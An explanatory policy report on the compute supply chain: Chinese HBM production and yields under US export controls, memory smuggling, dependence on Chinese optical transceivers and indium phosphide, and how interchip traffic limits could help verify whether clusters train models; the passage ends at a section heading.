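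Part of the explanation may be that HiBL is not really HBM. Epoch AI points out that a purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes per second, is also half that of the older Ascend 910C. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, and that CXMT could have supplied it.

HiZQ is harder to explain this way. The 950DT has room for four stacks, so each must deliver about 1 terabyte per second to meet Huawei's specification. Standard HBM3E can reach 1.228 terabytes per second, but standard HBM3 reaches only about 0.82. If CXMT's product performs like HBM3, four stacks would provide roughly 3.3 terabytes per second, which is below the specification. HBM3E from Samsung or SK Hynix would meet it.

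*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on interviews with Huawei customers and smugglers, that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei has reportedly asked some of these customers to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

Huawei may want to manufacture memory as well as design it. ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays claims that Huawei is building DRAM factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen. Huawei denies the claims.

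Huawei is due to present a custom HBM in February 2027 with five layers of silicon and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). It would have twice HBM4's bandwidth only if each connection ran as fast as HBM4's. *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) says it is unclear how close the design is to commercial production.

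### Why HBM is hard to make

An HBM manufacturer starts with DRAM wafers and puts them through extra steps that ordinary memory does not need. It etches deep, narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias. It glues each wafer to a temporary carrier so that the wafer does not break while being ground down to about 50 micrometers. It then cuts the wafer into dies, stacks 8 or 12 of them, and joins them, usually with tiny solder bumps. It has to test the dies before stacking and the stack afterward, because one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack.

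Small losses therefore multiply. In a simple model where every layer has the same chance of success, the yield of a stack is

*stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)*

With eight layers, a success rate of 95.6 percent per layer gives a yield of 70 percent, about the same as SK Hynix's. A success rate of 84 percent gives a yield of 25 percent, in the middle of CXMT's reported range. With 12 layers, the same success rates would give yields of 59 and 12 percent. Real factories also lose material in other ways, but a modest difference in the success rate per layer can produce a large difference in yield.

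Most of the machines for this work come from outside China. Epoch AI compiled a list of the main suppliers and whether export controls cover their tools:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools are; Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
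| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Attaching temporary carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No |
| Hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly without solder | Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

CXMT also relies on lithography machines that it stockpiled from the Dutch company ASML to print the DRAM dies themselves.

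Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the controls on stacking equipment still let CXMT buy leading tools for through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers. They thought the restrictions on bonding machines from South Korea's Hanmi mattered less, because a manufacturer can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. The Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity for vias and stacking, so CXMT could outsource those steps if a control targeted it alone. China is also developing its own tools, and the equipment maker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

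If CXMT can buy most of the stacking tools, inexperience probably explains much of its low yield. That would make the export control less effective, since practice can improve yields without new imports. But US rules also keep CXMT from buying some of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the yield loss is due to that.

### How many AI chips the memory allows

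The supply of stacks sets a ceiling on the number of AI chips:

*maximum chips = usable stacks ÷ stacks per chip*

Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes eight, so the ceiling is

*2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips*

They gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and the upper end would need 2.4 million stacks. Some chips fail during packaging, when the manufacturer joins the memory to the processor. If 80 percent survive, as Epoch AI assumes, 2 million stacks make 200,000 working chips.

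The yield of the stacks themselves matters even more. Suppose CXMT starts making 4 million stacks. At a 25 percent yield, it gets 1 million usable stacks, enough for 100,000 working 910Cs after packaging losses. At SK Hynix's 70 percent yield, the same number of starts would be enough for 280,000.

The number of chips Huawei can make from a given supply of memory also depends on the chip's design. The 950DT needs four stacks, half as many as the 910C, but each stack in its smaller, 96-gigabyte version must hold 24 gigabytes, compared with 16 in the 910C. That version therefore uses only a quarter less memory per chip, measured in gigabytes.

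**Adding the stockpile.** Huawei also had foreign memory left over from before the US control. Epoch AI assumes that it received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies had accumulated, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used them in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Allowing for packaging losses, that took 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs:

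*2,800,000 ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000*

Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026. The smuggling figure is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About one in six, or 240,000, will use HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. Half will be 950PRs without HBM. Another 430,000 will be 910Cs with older foreign memory, and 80,000 will be 950DTs with newly smuggled memory.

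Grunewald and Akula were more optimistic about Chinese production, expecting about 7 million "dies" of HBM in 2026, enough for roughly 600,000 AI chips. Their arithmetic works only if they meant stacks. At eight stacks per chip, 7 million stacks would be enough for 875,000 chips, and 70 percent of that is about 612,000. If they meant individual dies, in stacks of eight, the same calculation gives fewer than 80,000 chips.

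The news from October makes the higher estimate look unlikely, and even 240,000 chips, which would need 960,000 good stacks, may be too many. Epoch AI assumes five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so HBM3E wafers that CXMT started in November could not become finished chips until 2027. The stacks would have to be earlier Chinese HBM3 instead.

### Other kinds of memory

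Huawei could also design chips that need less HBM or none, though how well they work would depend on the task. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer piece by piece (decode). Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it reads, so slow memory does limited harm. Decode is limited by memory speed, a problem known as the memory wall, because every step needs all the model's weights and stored data from the conversation so far.

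The table compares the alternatives with HBM. The fifth column uses the earlier example of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights.

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 18 ms | Training and decode |
| GDDR7 | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 44 ms | Prefill |
| LPDDR (probable) | Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 44 ms | Prefill |
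| SRAM | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | Does not fit on one | Fast decode; training with added external memory |
| Custom 3D DRAM | CXMT samples | Not public | Not public | Unknown | Intended for inference |

**Graphics memory (GDDR).** Graphics cards use GDDR, which sits on the circuit board around the processor and needs no stacking. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 the closest match to the 950PR and suspects that some US laboratories use it for prefill. It is a poor choice for training leading models because a large part of that training is now reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers and learns from their scores, so the chips spend much of their time on decode. Patel and colleagues judged both GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for reinforcement learning and for running models at large scale.

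**Low-power memory (LPDDR).** LPDDR has the same weakness, but CXMT can already make it in large quantities. By early 2026 it was producing enough for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs. Huawei can use these chips to process prompts and save its scarce HBM for 950DTs, which generate the answers. Huawei would still need HBM, since a data center with only 950PRs would generate answers slowly. Its published plans through 2029 do not include more chips like the 950PR, though Epoch AI notes that a severe shortage or algorithms that need less memory could change that.

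**On-chip memory (SRAM).** SRAM is built into the processor itself and is extremely fast, but it takes up a lot of silicon. The first chip from the US company Groq has 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights would need more than 300 of them. Cerebras, another US company, makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, but it still holds less than half as much as the four stacks in the smaller 950DT. Relying on SRAM would replace China's memory shortage with a wafer shortage, because it would use up the advanced wafers from SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, that Huawei needs for its processors. SRAM could still suit a service that needs very quick answers from a modest model.

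**Custom 3D DRAM.** The most ambitious alternative is to stack memory above or below the processor instead of beside it. In an ordinary package, data enters through the processor's edges. Doubling the width of a square chip quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so computing power grows faster than the room for memory connections. Stacked memory could connect across the processor's whole surface.

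*China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that CXMT is pursuing customized DRAM stacked on the processor. Chinese companies have made several sample chips and have projects under way with customers. Samsung and SK Hynix are moving more cautiously because they earn most of their money from standard memory. It is unclear whether the design can match HBM at inference, what it will cost or how many of the chips will work. Stacking memory on a hot processor also makes cooling harder. The design depends on hybrid bonding, but China can still buy most of the tools for it.

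### Delay and self-sufficiency

Supporters of the US control argue that it is delaying China by years. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM for all of SMIC's advanced production, China could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but they expected at most 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. The first number is a theoretical maximum, because SMIC also makes phone chips and other products, but the shortage is real. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026. Cambricon's latest sales also fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

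Smugglers' prices also show how little adequate memory China has. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four in a 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. Some of this memory arrives attached to decoy processors, a method that SemiAnalysis thought had stopped in 2025. Workshops in mainland China heat the packages to soften the solder and lift off the memory, and many stacks crack or warp in the process, according to Stan. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

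CXMT's decision to start production with such a low yield supports the objection that the control guarantees Chinese memory makers a market. Few designers would pay more for slower memory if they could buy from SK Hynix. CXMT has also moved fast, going from second-generation HBM to HBM3E samples within a year. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

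The control is probably not the only reason for that effort. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, the year of the rule. By then the AI boom had made HBM highly profitable, which would have attracted a large DRAM producer anyway.

The two arguments also concern different periods, and both could be right. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese producers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But it expects the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips will provide more computing power per gigabyte of memory. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

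The production record so far supports the case for delay. Two years after the control took effect, CXMT has samples and a trial line, and Huawei is still looking for Korean memory. The case for faster self-sufficiency rests mostly on plans for 2027 and 2028. T-Head and Cambricon could begin using CXMT's HBM3E in commercial chips in 2027 if their tests go well, and a yield near 70 percent by then would nearly triple CXMT's output per wafer.

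## Optical transceivers and the dispute over Chinese suppliers

American data centers depend on Chinese suppliers for optical transceivers, the modules that convert between electrical signals and light at each end of a fiber, whereas Chinese companies depend on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory. The US government has been considering a ban on new Chinese transceiver models. Since February 2025, China has required export licenses for indium phosphide, the crystal on which manufacturers build the transceivers' lasers.

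### What a transceiver contains

A data center transceiver is a metal module about as long as a finger that plugs into a network switch or a server. A digital signal processor cleans up the electrical signal, which weakens and blurs as it crosses the circuit board. A laser supplies a steady beam of infrared light, and a modulator varies the beam's brightness to carry the data. At the other end of the fiber, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal, and a second signal processor recovers the data. A link needs a module at each end, and each module can both send and receive.

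AI data centers now buy modules that carry 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits per second, usually over eight parallel channels. An 800-gigabit module needs 4 to 8 laser chips and a 1.6-terabit module needs 8 to 16, according to Huxiu's *磷化铟衬底价格暴涨250% 国产6英寸技术突破改写供应链格局* (2026), a Chinese business commentary.

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) identifies the leading makers of signal processors, lasers and complete modules. Makers of the other parts are harder to rank.

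| Part | Main makers |
|---|---|
| Signal processor | Broadcom and Marvell (US) |
| Laser | Lumentum and Coherent (US), Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) |
| Modulator | The laser makers, when it shares a chip with the laser; otherwise factories that make silicon optical chips |
| Detector | Several optical chip companies, including Coherent and Broadcom |
| Complete module | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent (US), and contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, which has its main factories in Thailand |

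### How many transceivers an AI chip needs

The number depends on the network. Suppose each GPU has an 800-gigabit connection, as at Microsoft's Fairwater campus, and the network has three layers of switches with enough capacity for every GPU to send at full speed. Each GPU then needs 800 gigabits of capacity on three links: from the GPU to the first layer, from the first layer to the second, and from the second to the third. Three links have six ends, one at the GPU and five at switches. If the operator puts an 800-gigabit module at the GPU and 1.6-terabit modules at the switches, each switch module can serve two links:

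*modules per GPU = 1 + (5 × ½) = 3.5*

A smaller network with two layers of switches has four link ends per GPU and needs 2.5 transceivers per GPU. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would therefore use 250,000 to 350,000 transceivers. Some data centers need millions, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

### Two-way dependence

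Counterpoint Research estimates that Chinese companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the world's data center transceivers in 2025 and earned about 60 percent of the revenue. Innolight led with about 27 percent of revenue, followed by Coherent with 17 percent and then Eoptolink. Lumentum had about 6 percent, though it is more important as a supplier of lasers. If the unit and revenue figures cover the same products, Chinese transceivers sold for about a quarter less on average than others.

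TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), republished in full by I-Connect007, gives a lower figure. It forecasts that Chinese companies will have 56 percent of global contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Martindale's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) presents this figure as China's share of the global market. The forecast covers production capacity, whereas Counterpoint counted companies' sales in 2025. TrendForce attributes 46 percent of world capacity to Innolight, Eoptolink and other Chinese companies that mainly serve North America.

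Chinese companies probably have a stronger position in US AI data centers than either world total suggests. Innolight and Eoptolink together supply most of the high-speed transceivers in US data centers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026).

The Chinese companies in turn depend on US suppliers and customers. They buy their signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, and many of their lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Counterpoint estimates that more than 90 percent of leading Chinese module makers' revenue from 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules comes from overseas, mostly from US cloud companies. It attributes this to US chip controls, which keep Chinese clusters smaller and less dense, so 100- or 400-gigabit modules are enough for them.

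Either government could therefore disrupt the other's supply, but doing so would seriously hurt its own companies. If Washington stopped sales of signal processors to Innolight, American data centers would lose the modules Innolight makes for them. If Beijing stopped exports of modules, American buyers would have trouble replacing them, but the ban would also hurt two of China's most successful technology companies.

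The leverage the US gets from signal processors may also weaken. I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* reports growing interest in linear pluggable optics, a design that leaves the signal processor out of the module to save power. The switch chip then has to do more of the signal processing, so these modules suit shorter and cleaner connections.

### The US plan to restrict new Chinese models

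Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC cannot authorize equipment on its Covered List, which contains equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models authorized before a listing usually remain legal, but every new model or variant needs its own authorization.

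The FCC first used its Covered List against individual companies such as Huawei. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes the list's expansion to whole categories of foreign products. The commission added foreign-made drones in December 2025, routers in April 2026, and advanced robots and power inverters in July. According to the FCC's fact sheet, the July decision does not affect existing models.

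On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the commission was drafting a similar ban on new Chinese optical transceivers. Officials wanted it to take effect before the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. They feared that China could use the modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centers. They also wanted to act before Chinese modules became as hard to remove as Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which was expensive and took years to replace.

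The fear of data theft is open to doubt. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* notes that stealing data through a transceiver is not very easy. A module has no connection of its own outside the data center, so stolen data would have to leave through the data center's network. Two network equipment makers speculated to Fierce Network that the government might be trying to remove a chokepoint in critical infrastructure. Sabotage is easier to imagine than theft, because each module runs its own software and a hidden flaw could make thousands of them fail together.

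**Scope.** The FCC has published no draft. TrendForce noted in August that nobody outside the government knew how the FCC would define a "new model" or a "Chinese manufacturer", or whether it would allow a transition period. The second definition matters because Innolight and Eoptolink often assemble and test modules for American customers in large factories they have built in Thailand. The table assumes that a module is made where its final assembly takes place.

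| What the FCC might ban | New Innolight modules from Thailand | New Coherent modules from Southeast Asia | Models already authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules made in China | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Modules made in any foreign country | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Modules from named Chinese companies | Banned | Allowed | Banned, if a named company makes them |

Suppliers could easily avoid a ban on modules made in China by moving final assembly to another country. A ban on all foreign modules would be much harder to avoid but would also block most of the alternatives. In *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), Arnold & Porter expected the commission to define any ban by place of production, as it did for inverters.

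Naming companies on the FCC's Covered List would have the most immediate effect. Under a rule the FCC adopted on June 26, companies named on the list can no longer export even their older, authorized models to the United States, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). Innolight is not on the Covered List, but in June the Pentagon added it to a separate list of Chinese military companies, which limits purchases for government contracts.

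In response to the August report, Innolight said that the FCC had issued no document on the subject, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026) reports that Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16 percent in a day.

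Counterpoint judged that Coherent, Lumentum and other Western companies could not take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, because they lack the necessary cleanrooms, automated packaging lines and manufacturing yields. In *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026), Cignal AI expects Fabrinet to need years to replace the Chinese companies. It considers the main bottleneck to be assembly, testing and customer-approved factories rather than lasers, since companies outside China make most high-end lasers.

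The equipment makers who spoke to Fierce Network were more pessimistic about production in the United States. They estimated that building a factory in a rush would take two to three years, and building the whole supply chain perhaps five to ten. One of them said customers expected to pay 5 to 7 percent more for American modules, while manufacturers thought the difference would be closer to 25 percent. Both companies would suffer from a ban, so they have a reason to emphasize the harm it would do. But the market research firms Counterpoint and Cignal AI also expect a long delay.

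These estimates assume that buyers lose most of their Chinese modules, but a ban on new models would not cause that at first. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, warned that a ban could nearly halt data center construction and leave AI chips idle. That could happen if the FCC banned Innolight by name or applied the rule to modules already in production. If existing 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit models remained legal, builders could keep buying them, and the main harm would come later, when customers wanted faster ones.

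Miller's group asked the FCC on August 13 to leave transceivers off the list. Microsoft and a few other companies made a similar case to White House officials a few weeks after the August report. In September, the commission finished a separate rule on equipment authorization. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that the rule bans devices with certain logic components from companies on the Covered List. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) reports that it does not cover transceivers. The omission reassured the industry but did not end the import plan.

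The plan has reportedly narrowed since then. In October the investment bank Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering a ban only on modules of 3.2 terabits per second, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters in November that this was one option. Manufacturers are not expected to mass-produce these modules until 2028, and data centers would not install them widely until 2029. This would give Western companies more than two years to expand, though Counterpoint's estimate suggests that two years may still be too short.

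Members of Congress from both parties also introduced a bill in September to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems. The bill would affect far fewer buyers than an FCC ban. By mid-November the FCC had not commented publicly on its plan.

Transceivers are a poor way for the United States to deny computing power to China, because a US import ban would leave China's own supply intact and mainly slow American data centers. China has more leverage here, at least until Western factories expand.

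### China's licenses for indium phosphide

Silicon is a poor material for lasers, so manufacturers grow very thin layers on indium phosphide wafers to make lasers at the wavelengths that optical fiber carries best. Even "silicon photonics" modules, which put the modulators on a silicon chip, need indium phosphide lasers.

In February 2025, China began requiring export licenses for indium phosphide, two chemicals used to grow the laser layers, and the related production technology (Zhou 2026, *The Material Crunch*). Beijing can approve, delay or refuse each application.

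The control affects a few companies. Huxiu puts Sumitomo of Japan at 40 to 60 percent of the wafer market and AXT at 30 to 40 percent. AXT is a California company, but its factories are in China, so its exports need Chinese licenses. China also produces about 70 percent of the world's indium, mostly as a by-product of zinc and lead. Other countries can't expand production quickly, because their output depends on how much zinc and lead they process.

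The firmest sales figures come from AXT's accounts. Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* reports that the company's indium phosphide revenue was only $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, when it was still waiting for its first permits, which China granted in late June. Indium phosphide revenue rose to $13.1 million in the next quarter and to $54.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, by which time AXT had more than doubled its capacity, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

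AXT's revenue is an imperfect measure of its exports. More than half of its total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from customers in China, and sales to them need no export license. Rising prices also lifted revenue. Still, AXT's accounts show a bad quarter followed by rapid growth, which contradicts Huxiu's claim that the controls brought the company's supply almost to a standstill.

**Volumes and prices.** Huxiu gives the most detailed market figures, though it does not explain how it obtained them. It estimates that demand in 2026, measured in two-inch wafers, will be 2.6 to 3 million, against a production capacity of about 750,000. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the rapid growth in transceiver sales would be hard to explain if laser makers could get only a quarter of the wafers they needed. Buyers in a shortage often order more than they need or place the same order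 with several suppliers, and an estimate based on orders would include the excess.

According to Huxiu, the price of a high-end wafer rose from $800 to between $2,300 and $2,500 in a little over a year, an increase of about 190 to 210 percent, which is less than the 250 percent in Huxiu's headline. The licenses are only one cause, since demand from AI data centers grew at the same time.

Other reports confirm a shortage without measuring it. *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) describes delayed licenses and soaring prices. *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026) reports that Coherent warned of a shortage in early May 2026 and that its chief executive was traveling with a US business delegation about a week later. China began approving another batch of exports in late May, but industry sources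 cited in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) said it would not end the shortage soon.

Coherent also agreed to pay AXT $22.3 million in advance to reserve six-inch wafer capacity for three years, according to *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* (Wang, 2026). The contract secures a place in AXT's production schedule, but not a Chinese license.

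**How well the control could work.** Indium phosphide meets the tests of supplier concentration and substitutability better than finished transceivers do, but a control on it would be easier to evade because even a large cluster needs very little of it. By Huxiu's figures, the three-layer network described above requires 24 to 48 laser chips per GPU, or 2.4 to 4.8 million for 100,000 GPUs. If a two-inch wafer yields only 500 good lasers, the cluster would need 4,800 to 9,600 wafers. These would weigh about 16 to 33 kilograms and cost $12 to $24 million at $2,500 each, compared with billions for the GPUs.

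A smuggler could carry that much in a few suitcases, and a laser maker could store several years' supply in a small room. But laser makers need wafers of consistent quality from a supplier they have tested, which makes smuggling less attractive. Because wafers are such a small cost, buyers will pay almost any price for them, so higher prices alone would not stop a cluster. Sumitomo is another source, but it already sells all it can make and cannot replace AXT quickly.

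The licenses have so far caused delays and raised costs but have not cut off supply. Over time they may also encourage production elsewhere, as the US control on HBM has encouraged production in China. China is also improving its own supply. In August 2025, a laboratory in Wuhan and a subsidiary of Yunnan Germanium developed six-inch wafers with a yield of 70 to 75 percent, according to Huxiu.

### Using fewer or different transceivers

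Operators can reduce their need for a particular kind of transceiver in several ways. The table applies each of them to a three-layer network in which every GPU has an 800-gigabit connection. The last column shows how many GPUs 350,000 transceivers could connect.

| Network design | Transceivers per GPU | GPUs connected by 350,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 800-gigabit modules at GPUs, 1.6-terabit at switches | 3.5 | 100,000 |
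| The same, with copper cables from GPUs to the first switches | 2 | 175,000 |
| The same, with optical circuit switches in the top layer | 3 | 117,000 |
| The same, with co-packaged optics in every switch | 1 | 350,000 |
| 800-gigabit modules throughout | 6 | 58,000 |
| 400-gigabit modules throughout | 12 | 29,000 |

Copper cable is cheap and reliable, and Nvidia already uses it to connect the GPUs within a rack. At the speeds of the newest modules, however, a plain copper cable works over only a meter or two. TrendForce (2026) expects copper to reach its limits in signal quality and power use as speeds rise. Copper can replace many of the shortest optical links if the operator puts switches close to the GPUs, but it can't connect one end of a building to the other.

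**Co-packaged optics** moves the optical parts out of the removable module and puts them beside the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels only a short distance. This saves power and shifts much of the work from module assemblers such as Innolight to the companies that make and package switches. Each switch still needs lasers, so the design does little to reduce dependence on indium phosphide. TrendForce warns that an FCC ban could also cover Chinese parts inside these switches.

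Co-packaged optics will not replace removable transceivers soon. TrendForce (2026) forecasts that the market for co-packaged and similar designs will be worth more than $39 billion in 2030, growing fastest in 2028 and 2029, while the market for removable transceivers will still be worth nearly $26 billion. Part of the growth in co-packaged and similar designs will come from links that now use copper.

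An optical circuit switch redirects light using tiny mirrors or similar devices, whereas an ordinary switch converts the light into electricity, reads where each packet of data should go, and converts it back. The optical switch therefore needs no transceivers of its own, and it works with faster transceivers as they become available. Google uses such switches to connect its TPUs. They change connections too slowly to direct individual packets, so they work best where traffic is predictable. They eliminate only the transceivers in the layer of switches they replace.

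A buyer who can't get 3.2-terabit modules can install two 1.6-terabit modules instead. This takes more power, fiber and switch ports, but no new technology. A limit on each module's speed would therefore do little to deny anyone computing power. BIS avoided the same problem with HBM by limiting bandwidth density.

### Transceiver shipments as a measure of cluster size

Large orders of transceivers could help a regulator find large clusters, because chips that train a model together need fast links and operators usually order transceivers before the cluster begins work. But the table shows that orders would give only a rough estimate of a cluster's size. A shipment of 350,000 transceivers could be enough for 29,000 GPUs or for 350,000, depending on the design. Knowing that the shipment contained the usual mix of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules would narrow the range, but the buyer might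 still be using copper or co-packaged optics. A cluster that used both could do without removable transceivers.

Transceiver purchases are also a less reliable sign of AI development than HBM purchases. A few AI chip companies use nearly all HBM, but cloud companies use transceivers for storage, web services and connections between buildings, and telecom companies use them in broadband and wireless networks. The fastest transceivers are the clearest sign of AI use. In 2026 a buyer of 1.6-terabit modules is probably building an AI cluster, while almost any network operator could be buying 100-gigabit modules. The 1.6-terabit modules will become a weaker sign as they get cheaper and more common.

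Public trade records are of little use for tracking transceivers. Customs authorities generally classify them under the same international six-digit code as routers, switches and other network equipment. A Chinese company's modules may also ship from Thailand and pass through a distributor, so the records may not identify the company that will use the modules.

A regulator would do better to ask manufacturers. Seven of the ten largest transceiver makers are Chinese, according to LightCounting, a market research firm that Stanciuc cites, so a complete count of modules would require the Chinese government's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the United States could get a partial count by having Broadcom and Marvell report their sales of signal processors by speed. From those sales, a regulator could estimate a rough upper limit on the number of conventional modules, but not learn who bought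 them. The count would also omit linear modules, which have no signal processor.

Individual transceivers are easier to track than HBM stacks. Each module stores its manufacturer, model and serial number electronically, and the switch can read them while the module is in use. At a declared data center, inspectors could compare these details with the manufacturers' sales records. Someone could rewrite the stored information to deceive them, as sellers of compatible modules already do to make them work with different brands of switch. Inspectors would therefore need to examine some modules by hand, or have manufacturers protect the serial numbers with a cryptographic signature.

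Finding an undeclared data center this way would be much harder. A cluster of ten thousand GPUs, which would draw roughly 10 megawatts, needs 25,000 to 35,000 transceivers in the usual design. TrendForce values the AI transceiver market at $26 billion in 2026, or about 32 million transceivers at an assumed average price of $800. The hidden cluster would take about 0.1 percent of them. An operator could collect that many from spare stock, used equipment or several small orders without noticeably changing anyone's sales.

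## Limiting and measuring traffic between AI chips

Transceiver sales give at best a rough idea of how many chips a cluster contains. At a data center inspectors already know about, the traffic between chips could also help show what the chips are doing, because training a large model takes far more communication between chips than running one. An agreement could let operators run existing models but cap this traffic so that operators can't train new ones. It could also require devices that record the traffic, so inspectors can compare it with the work the operator declared.

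### Why training needs fast links

To train a large model quickly, developers load copies of it onto many groups of chips and give each group different text. In every step, each group calculates small corrections, called gradients, to the model's weights. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy starts the next step with the same weights.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Each gradient takes up two bytes:

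*671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes*

Each group sends and receives about that much in every step, and a step takes roughly 10 seconds. The table shows how long a rack of 72 GPUs would take to send one set of gradients, assuming it can send and receive at the same time.

| Connection from the rack to the others | Time to send 1.34 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second for each GPU | 0.2 seconds |
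| 25 gigabits per second for the whole rack | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second, an ordinary internet connection | 30 hours |
| 8 megabits (1 megabyte) per second | 15.5 days |

With the fastest links, the exchange fits easily into a 10-second step. With the slowest, 100,000 steps would take more than 4,000 years.

Running a model for users (inference) needs far less bandwidth between racks than training, because a copy on one rack only receives questions and sends answers, and does not need to communicate with copies on other racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that each GPU handles up to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at two bytes each, so a rack of 72 would need about 1.4 megabytes per second. Training needs 134 gigabytes per second in each direction, more than 90,000 times as much.

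Training and inference both need fast links between the chips within a group, because a large model does not fit on one chip. A limit meant to stop training but allow inference therefore has to apply to the links between groups.

### The US bandwidth threshold of 2022

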